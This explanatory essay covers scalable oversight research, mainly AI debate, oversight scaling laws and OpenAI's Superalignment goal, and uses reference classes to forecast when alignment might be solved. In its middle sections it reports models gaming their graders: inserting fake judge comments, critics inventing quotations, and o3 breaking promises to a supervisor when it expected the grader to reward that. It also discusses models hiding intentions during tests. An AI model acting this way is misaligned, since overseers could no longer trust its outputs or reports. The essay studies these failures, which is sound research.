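Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The researchers compared this with the same procedure without the critic. They scored judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

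| Debater (problems it can solve alone) | Judge (problems it can solve alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points, within the noise |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points, within the noise |

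Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because rewarding wrong solutions teaches a model bad habits. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique may be nearly as good as a full debate and would use fewer resources.

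People have more trouble judging debates when they start with a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, one of them true.

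| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but individual readers may not have ended up doing better than guessing, which would have been right 50 percent of the time. Judging from the percentages, probably about 92 people read a debate, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. The AI judges had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers, and Sonnet's decline could also be due to chance. The result for groups is more encouraging, and it suggests that developers who rely on debate should ask several people for a verdict.

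### Training a model with a critic

The experiments above used debate only to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate during training, when a model has thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Reward hacking means getting high rewards by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

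The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Flash wrote a solution as solver, then a short attack on that solution as critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

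Without the critic, the solver soon learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did so about 90 percent of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With the critic, the solver did not use such tricks, and its accuracy stayed close to its peak.

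| Training signal | Best accuracy | Gap recovered, counted from the judge's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the judge solves the problems itself) | 66.7% | 0% |
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 56% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | 76% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 100% |

Kenton and colleagues report recovering 45 percent of the gap, with training with the judge alone as the floor ((74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63)). If the floor is the judge's own accuracy, the same result recovers 76 percent, but training with the judge alone already recovers 56 percent. The percentage recovered therefore means little unless the researchers state the floor.

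The critic raised the best accuracy by only two points. It helped more by keeping accuracy from collapsing during training, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. A rebuttal from the solver partly offset this. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections. Both experiments used mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have much more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one on questions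 of value or judgement.

### What happens as the gap widens

An oversight method has to keep working as the overseen system gets stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured this with four games between AI models: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game in which an overseer must decide whether to trust an adviser. The players had Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent of the points.

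One proposed way to oversee a much stronger system is to use a chain of models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Adding steps makes each check easier but also adds chances of failure. If the rules of a game give the overseer a 400-point advantage and the system it checks is 400 points stronger, a single check succeeds half the time.

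| Steps in the chain | Gap at each step | Chance that one check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% |

The best chain here has two steps and fails about 42 percent of the time. For the actual games, at a gap of 400 points, Engels estimated that chains would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 percent in the other three. The rates fell as the overseen systems got stronger. These games are simplified, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real supervision, but even the highest would be far too low for a safety measure.

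### Models that learn to please the grader

All of these methods improve the grader, the person or program that scores a model's work. With a better grader, a model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that. Its work would look the same in both cases whenever the grader's scores are correct.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version further on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.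 They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the later version mostly did what it thought the grader would reward, even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict. The same tendency grew during training on tests of coding style, though more on some than others. Deliberate training in cheating strengthened it further. In an open model from OpenAI, such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

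This is strong evidence that training can produce the problem, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's released models, which the company also trains for safety. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training reliably fixes the problem. Such training may only teach the model what graders reward in one more kind of situation.

The finding means that scalable oversight needs more than a better grader. A model that optimises for its grader's approval will behave well under a good grader and exploit a flawed one. Even if it passed every oversight test, developers would not know how it would act when it predicted that nobody was grading.

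### OpenAI's four-year target

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", where superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it could be trusted, and have it solve the remaining alignment problems. Scalable oversight was to provide part of that system's training.

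The announcement also defined success, which few of the old AI forecasts did. OpenAI would have to convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved, but it did not specify how many people in that community had to agree.

In an interview that month, published by Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike gave two interim targets.

| Due | Target | Position in December 2026 |
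|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Know which techniques would make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy | No agreed set of techniques for work that people cannot check |
| Mid-2026 | Have the automated researcher mostly finished | AI agents do well on research that a program can score, and badly on open-ended questions |
| Mid-2027 | Solve the alignment of superintelligence | Unsolved |

Leike told Filan that the team picked four years partly because it was ambitious but felt achievable, and partly because a solution by then would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. The date was therefore as much a target as an estimate. He did expect success, however, and told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

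In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25. OpenAI said other research groups would absorb the work, according to Quartz. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it received nothing close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One said nobody had ever settled whether the promise meant 20 percent every year or 5 percent a year for four years.

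The deadline is seven months away. On Metaculus, 218 people put the chance that OpenAI will announce a solution by 30 June 2027 at 1 percent (Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*). That figure partly reflects the end of the team, and another company might solve the problem first. A missed deadline would therefore be weak evidence of how hard the problem is. American translation research after the ALPAC report is a similar case, because its funding also ended before researchers had exhausted their methods.

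### The interpretability target and recent opinions

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. An overseer could use it to check whether a model is honest or only pleasing its grader. Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a longer estimate from Amodei, that reliably understanding the insides of models would take 5 to 10 years, which would mean between 2030 and 2035.

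The two dates are compatible, since it's possible to detect a problem without fully understanding it, as doctors do with many diseases. But detection also has a long way to go. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested in 2026 did little better than guessing on models trained to keep a secret.

Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, was more optimistic about alignment in January 2026 than ever. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that simple changes to training had made models much better behaved during 2025. In Anthropic's tests, models working on their own had almost stopped turning against their users. But Leike called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what today's models do, and he considered the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard tasks without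 clear answers but had made little progress. Its best guess was that reasoning doesn't help much on the subset of these tasks for which it has correct labels, which would leave scalable oversight nothing to improve.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and judges most current models to be pretty well aligned. Both work for a company that sells such models, which is a reason to discount their praise but makes their view that the main problem is still open more credible. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. None of the three offers a date for a solution.

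### Start date and finish lines

The start date is 2016, when Amodei and colleagues defined the problem, and several finish lines are possible.

| What counts as done | Year | Years after the start |
|---|---|---|
| People with an AI assistant beat both the assistant and unaided people | 2022 | 6 |
| Debate helps judges answer questions about a passage they can't see | 2023 | 7 |
| A strong model outperforms the weaker model that labelled its training data | 2023 | 7 |
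| A critic keeps a model from exploiting a weaker judge during mathematics training | 2026 | 10 |
| A method works on hard tasks without checkable answers | not by December 2026 | more than 10 |
| Developers can rely on the verdicts without checking them | not by December 2026 | more than 10 |

There is no agreed test date. A natural choice, based on sandwiching, is the year when non-specialists with AI help first match specialists across a wide range of difficult work. Results so far show that AI help makes judges better, which is an easier standard than matching specialists. Even a full match would test oversight only on work that some specialist can already judge.

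The date set for using scalable oversight has not arrived either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production. Leike defines scalable oversight more broadly, as any technique that uses AI to help people evaluate difficult work. By that definition it is already routine, because Claude does most of the reading when Anthropic's alignment researchers examine records of what the company's models did, although the researchers can still check those records themselves.

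The 2016 paper gave no deadline for scalable oversight, so there is no slip ratio to calculate. A 2023 forecast allowed four years for the broader goal of aligning superintelligence. About 3.4 of those years have passed, so this case is censored and not yet late. If the problem is still open after July 2027, its slip ratio will exceed 1 and grow by 0.25 each year.

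## Do alignment problems belong in the same class as vision and translation?

Automated fact-checking is similar enough to vision and translation that their history is a reasonable guide to how long it will take to solve. Lie detection and scalable oversight fit less well. Like vision and translation, they have vague goals and encouraging early demonstrations, but they get harder as AI models improve, and people may not notice when a method fails. If AI did none of the research, these differences would mostly make lie detection and scalable oversight take longer to solve than vision and translation did.

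### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn discussed the chance that a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis would live to 61. An insurer could look up how many fifty-year-old Englishmen reach 61, or how many people with tuberculosis do, and would get very different answers. Using both descriptions seems better, but the man also has a job, a diet and a family history. If the insurer keeps adding details, the class eventually contains only him, and there are no records of other people on which to base an estimate.

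This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates don't show which class to use. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that this affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. Hájek thinks part of the puzzle goes away if we treat all probabilities as conditional. An early AI problem and a mathematical conjecture have different chances of being solved within ten years, and both numbers can be correct. But someone planning for scalable oversight still has to pick one, and Hájek concedes that this difficulty remains.

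Scalable oversight could belong to at least three classes. If the hazard rate is constant, a half-life of 33 years gives a 19 percent chance of a solution in the next ten years (1 − 0.5^(10/33)).

| Reference class | Half-life | Chance of a solution in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Early AI problems | 33 years | 19% |
| Ambitious goals in science and engineering | 75 years | 9% |
| Mathematical conjectures, up to 2020 | 117 years | 6% |

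The 75-year figure is the median time for the 11 advances on Davidson's list, and it is probably too short because the list leaves out failed research programmes. With his more cautious first-trial probability of 1/300, a problem that has been open for ten years has only a 3 percent chance of being solved in the next ten (10/(300 + 10 + 9)). The conjecture figure predates the recent wave of AI results, including a counterexample to a geometry conjecture from 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

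The history of scalable oversight so far is weak evidence about which class it belongs to. At these rates, the chance that a problem stays open for its first ten years is 81 percent for an early AI problem, 91 percent for an ambitious goal and 94 percent for a conjecture. Even 50 years without a solution would favour the conjectures over the early AI problems by only about two to one, because a conjecture has a 74 percent chance of staying open that long and an early AI problem has a 35 percent chance.

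Statisticians have tools for choosing between classes. A blog post from the University of Kent describes a 2009 proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to use Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra quantity it has to estimate. The score is

2 × (number of rates) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

and a lower score is better. We can use it to ask whether the four old AI problems and the eight games on Allis's 1990 list should form one class. With a single solution rate for all of them, the score is 99.4. With separate rates for problems and games, it is 92.8, so the criterion favours two classes.

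That is useful, but it doesn't show which of the two classes scalable oversight belongs to. The only evidence we have on that is ten years without a solution, which would happen 81 percent of the time at the old problems' rate and 30 percent at the games' rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) similarly concludes that statistical methods in general can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer with thousands of customers, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

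### What alignment problems share with the old ones

One similarity is that the goals are vague. Researchers never agreed on what common sense was, and they don't agree on when a model "believes" something. AI forecasting more broadly has the same problem. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, mentions a colleague who knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. A vague goal makes it hard to tell when a problem has been solved, and can lead researchers to work on an easier problem instead.

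Small demonstrations have also encouraged people in both fields. The Georgetown machine translated a few dozen prepared sentences, and debate between models has helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't see. Treating either result as the first step on a continuous path to the goal would be Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy. This similarity explains why past forecasts were too early, so it is a reason to distrust a researcher who expects to solve scalable oversight in four years. It doesn't explain why the old problems took decades, so it doesn't support applying their half-life of 33 years to alignment.

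Problems such as vision and translation were easy for people but hard to specify. People can recognise a cup, for example, but couldn't write down the rules for doing so. Many alignment failures are also easy to recognise but hard to specify. Most people would see that a cleaning robot has cheated if it sweeps dirt under a rug, although they couldn't list every way to cheat in advance.

This similarity matters most because it led to the solution, in which neural networks learned from photographs people had labelled and documents people had translated. Fact-checking can use the same approach, because professional fact-checkers have published many verdicts and can produce more.

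Scalable oversight can't rely on human labels for the work that matters most, because people can't reliably label work they can't judge. Lie detection has a similar problem, since no one can label what a model believes from its answer. Researchers could still find a method that doesn't need human labels, as they did for chess, where the rules determine who won, but oversight of open-ended work has no such rules.

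### Five possible differences

Some of the features that people usually cite to distinguish alignment from vision and translation are less unusual than they seem.

| Feature of alignment problems | Effect on the expected time | Did an old problem share it? |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed test of success | Longer | Yes, common sense |
| The target moves as models grow stronger | Longer | No |
| Training can teach systems to exploit the measure | Longer | Partly, where programs passed tests by using shortcuts |
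| Progress in capabilities sets a deadline | Unclear | No |
| Failures may not show | Longer, although success may seem to come sooner | Partly, where raters missed errors in translations |

The lack of an agreed test is a poor reason to exclude alignment problems from the class. Common sense had no agreed test either, and the test researchers chose turned out to measure something else. Sempere describes a partial remedy from a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Forecasters ask several overlapping questions about a vague concept and combine the answers into an index. For scalable oversight, separate questions could cover code, scientific papers and business plans, so that one faulty test would distort the index less.

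A much larger difference is that alignment gets harder as AI systems become more capable. Russian did not get harder to translate as computers improved, and nobody replaced the photographs in ImageNet with harder ones each time a program did well. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that overseeing systems less capable than people should be fairly easy, because a person can read what the system did, identify any mistakes and correct them. People can't do this when a system's actions are too complex for them to understand. Hubinger, like Leike, judged that this had not really happened yet.

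Because the target moves, researchers can solve the problem and later find that the solution no longer works. Suppose an oversight method works on systems up to 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer, and researchers extend its range by 50 points a year. If the best systems are 300 points ahead today and gain 100 points a year, the method will work for two years and then fall further behind every year. A single test date would then be misleading.

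Stronger models may also be better assistants for overseers, which would slow or reverse this process. Hubinger adds that reading a model's internal calculations does not have to get harder as models improve. A more capable model can behave better during a test, but it isn't clear that it can avoid thinking about how it is behaving well only for the test. If researchers learn to read those thoughts reliably, the problem may stop getting harder.

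Old AI programs exploited their tests too. Some chose the right noun in Winograd sentences from word associations, and ImageNet programs relied on how people usually photograph objects. Those shortcuts were accidents of the data, and researchers could remove many of them by writing better questions. But a model that has learned to aim for high scores from its grader, as OpenAI's o3 increasingly did during one training run, may search the new questions for weaknesses as well. Researchers then need a measure that stays accurate even while training rewards the model for exploiting it, a stricter requirement than any of the old tests had to meet.

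The deadline mostly affects whether a solution arrives in time, not how long the research takes. We can estimate the chance that it does by comparing two hazard rates. If there is an even chance that systems too capable for people to oversee will arrive within five years, their rate is 0.693/5, or 13.9 percent a year. If scalable oversight has the old AI problems' rate of 2.1 percent a year and the two events are independent, the chance that it comes first is 2.1/(2.1 + 13.9), or about 13 percent. At the rate for conjectures, that chance is about 4 percent.

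The two events are not really independent, because capable AI can do some of the safety research. A deadline may also attract money and people, which would speed up the work. But Hubinger warns that developers racing each other may not have time to let an automated researcher finish, so the deadline could also make them stop too early.

The most serious objection to the comparison is that alignment failures may be hidden. Researchers solved all the old problems partly by making visible mistakes and correcting them. Anyone who knew the subject could see that an Air Force translation about "cages of different fabrics" was wrong, so engineers knew what to fix. But if an oversight method approves a dangerous program that nobody understands, people may not find out until the program does damage. The method may also pass its tests, so people could record the problem as solved years too early.

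Hubinger says the misbehaviour found in models so far was fairly easy to detect because the models often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. He expects later models to hide their intentions better. One remedy is to deliberately train models to misbehave, so that researchers know what an oversight method should find. These models, called model organisms, restore some of the trial and error that was possible in translation and vision. But what researchers learn from them may not apply to misbehaviour that arises by accident.

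### Steam engines and the Apollo programme

Some alignment researchers compare their work to projects outside AI. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with levels that include the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation. Hubinger thinks alignment is at the steam-engine level if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, and he expects them to manage that. But he thinks the Apollo level is still very possible and says we have little evidence against it.

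A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disagrees, arguing that building today's systems has already shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation, and that this is evidence about the hard part of the problem. Transformer reports that the researcher Dalrymple also finds current models more aligned than he expected, though he still puts existential risk from AI at 5 percent or more.

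*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that alignment might be too hard even at the steam-engine level. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, because no earlier steam device had needed them, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. In the essay's thought experiment, an engineer in 1765 will die if the first vehicle has any serious fault. The engineer could learn from decades of work on pumps and still not think of brakes.

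One commenter replies that AI development is more gradual than this. Developers train many smaller models of the same design before a large one, so they could practise on something much closer to the final vehicle than a pump is. The essay's argument therefore depends on how often a serious new fault appears between one model and the next. If methods that work on one model have a 95 percent chance of working on the next, they have about a 60 percent chance of working for ten steps in a row (0.95^10). At 99 percent per step, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

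Another commenter points out that "as hard as the steam engine" could refer to the total effort, whatever form it takes. Apollo is harder than the steam engine on Olah's scale, yet it took only eight years from President Kennedy's announcement in 1961 to the first landing in 1969. It employed about 400,000 people at its peak, while only a few inventors at a time worked on steam. We therefore can't use a project of similar difficulty to predict when alignment will be solved unless we also know how many people will work on alignment.

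### Computer security

Computer security resembles alignment in ways that vision and translation do not. Defenders face opponents who study each defence and look for a way around it, and a successful break-in can go unnoticed for months. There is also no point at which security is finished. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet, spread partly by sending other programs more text than they had reserved memory for. Attackers were still exploiting errors of this kind more than thirty years later.

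Solutions in this field also stop working over time. The US government adopted the encryption standard DES in 1977, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours. MD5, which gives each file a short fingerprint so that people can detect tampering, appeared in 1992. In 2004 researchers showed how to create two different files with the same fingerprint.

For a problem of this kind, the share of time that people are protected is more useful to estimate than the date the problem will be solved. If a defence lasts 15 years on average and replacing it after it fails takes five years, people are protected 15/(15 + 5) = 75 percent of the time. If stronger attackers cut the life of each defence to five years, the share falls to 50 percent. Scalable oversight could follow this pattern if the methods that work on each generation of models fail on the next.

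The example of security is partly encouraging. Banks and shops rely on imperfect security every day, so a field can be useful without ever solving its central problem. Hubinger supports a similar approach called control, which tries to make it as difficult as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage safety research. He describes it as a second layer of defence that would work for some range of capabilities and give researchers more time.

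Overseers also have advantages that security engineers lack. They can choose what a model learns, read its internal calculations and run it through the same situation thousands of times. But some security failures can be reversed, as when a bank refunds a stolen payment. If a single failure of oversight could be catastrophic, being protected 75 percent of the time would be far from enough.

### Whether any class is good enough

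Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction caused by AI has no reference class. They describe the difficulty of finding a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". Past experience is an excellent guide to coin tosses. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers are used for comparison, which is good enough for an insurance company. Political events such as a country leaving the euro are harder to estimate, because a forecaster could compare them with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. They consider AI extinction harder still, because nothing like it has ever happened.

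Their argument is weaker against forecasts of when a research problem will be solved, because people have solved thousands of research problems, including some vague and ambitious ones, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. They also accept that past technical breakthroughs can provide qualitative lessons, and they don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to help companies.

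Their standard for public policy still applies. They think a government that imposes costs on people must be able to explain the numbers behind its decision. If it based the length of an AI slowdown on a half-life of 33 years, it would have to explain why it compared alignment with vision and translation instead of mathematics, which would have given 117 years. A company deciding how to divide its research budget doesn't have to convince the public.

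In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to how loosely people use the term "outside view". He lists at least eight things they call by that name, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound weird. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. People then give their hunches the good reputation that reference class forecasting has earned elsewhere. He asks only that people name the method they are using, which can still be a reference class.

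Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, comparing scalable oversight with four old AI problems is an analogy. The four are not very similar to one another, since chess, unlike translation, has exact rules and a clear winner. Calling the comparison an analogy would not change the 19 percent figure, but it would make readers less likely to treat it as a measurement.

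Davidson defends using weak evidence because several poor arguments can together narrow the range of reasonable answers. He estimates a rate from each class, then gives more weight to the classes that seem more relevant. Of his four classes for human-level AI, he considers mathematical conjectures the least informative, even though they have the best data, because proving a conjecture is so unlike building an AI system. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply.

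Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied this approach to the risk that Narayanan and Kapoor say has no reference class. He compared advanced AI with new species, earlier inventions and faulty products, among other things. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted these comparisons.

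The range is wide but still informative, since most of Freitas-Groff's classes do not support odds of extinction above 50 percent. A sceptic would say that its width proves Narayanan and Kapoor right. Critics call such arguments "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach an extreme answer. In his exercise, people who focus on what humans did to other species should worry more.

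For scalable oversight, averaging the three classes in the earlier table with equal weights gives an 11 percent chance of a solution in the next ten years, and any other weights give between 6 and 19 percent. The games on Allis's list have a half-life of under six years, which implies a 70 percent chance, and adding them as a fourth class raises the equal-weight average to 26 percent. There is good reason to leave games out, because oversight has no exact rules or clear winner. But that reason comes from the details of the problem, so even a forecast based on past cases depends on the inside view.

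Sempere warns that the right class may not be on anyone's list, a problem that averaging can't fix. He suspects this is common in AI and points out that most observers failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He doesn't conclude that people should stop forecasting, since alternatives such as writing scenarios may assume even more about the future. A forecaster can reserve some weight for a class nobody has thought of. If that weight is 20 percent, and the chance of a solution in the unknown class could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the 11 percent average becomes a range of 9 to 29 percent.
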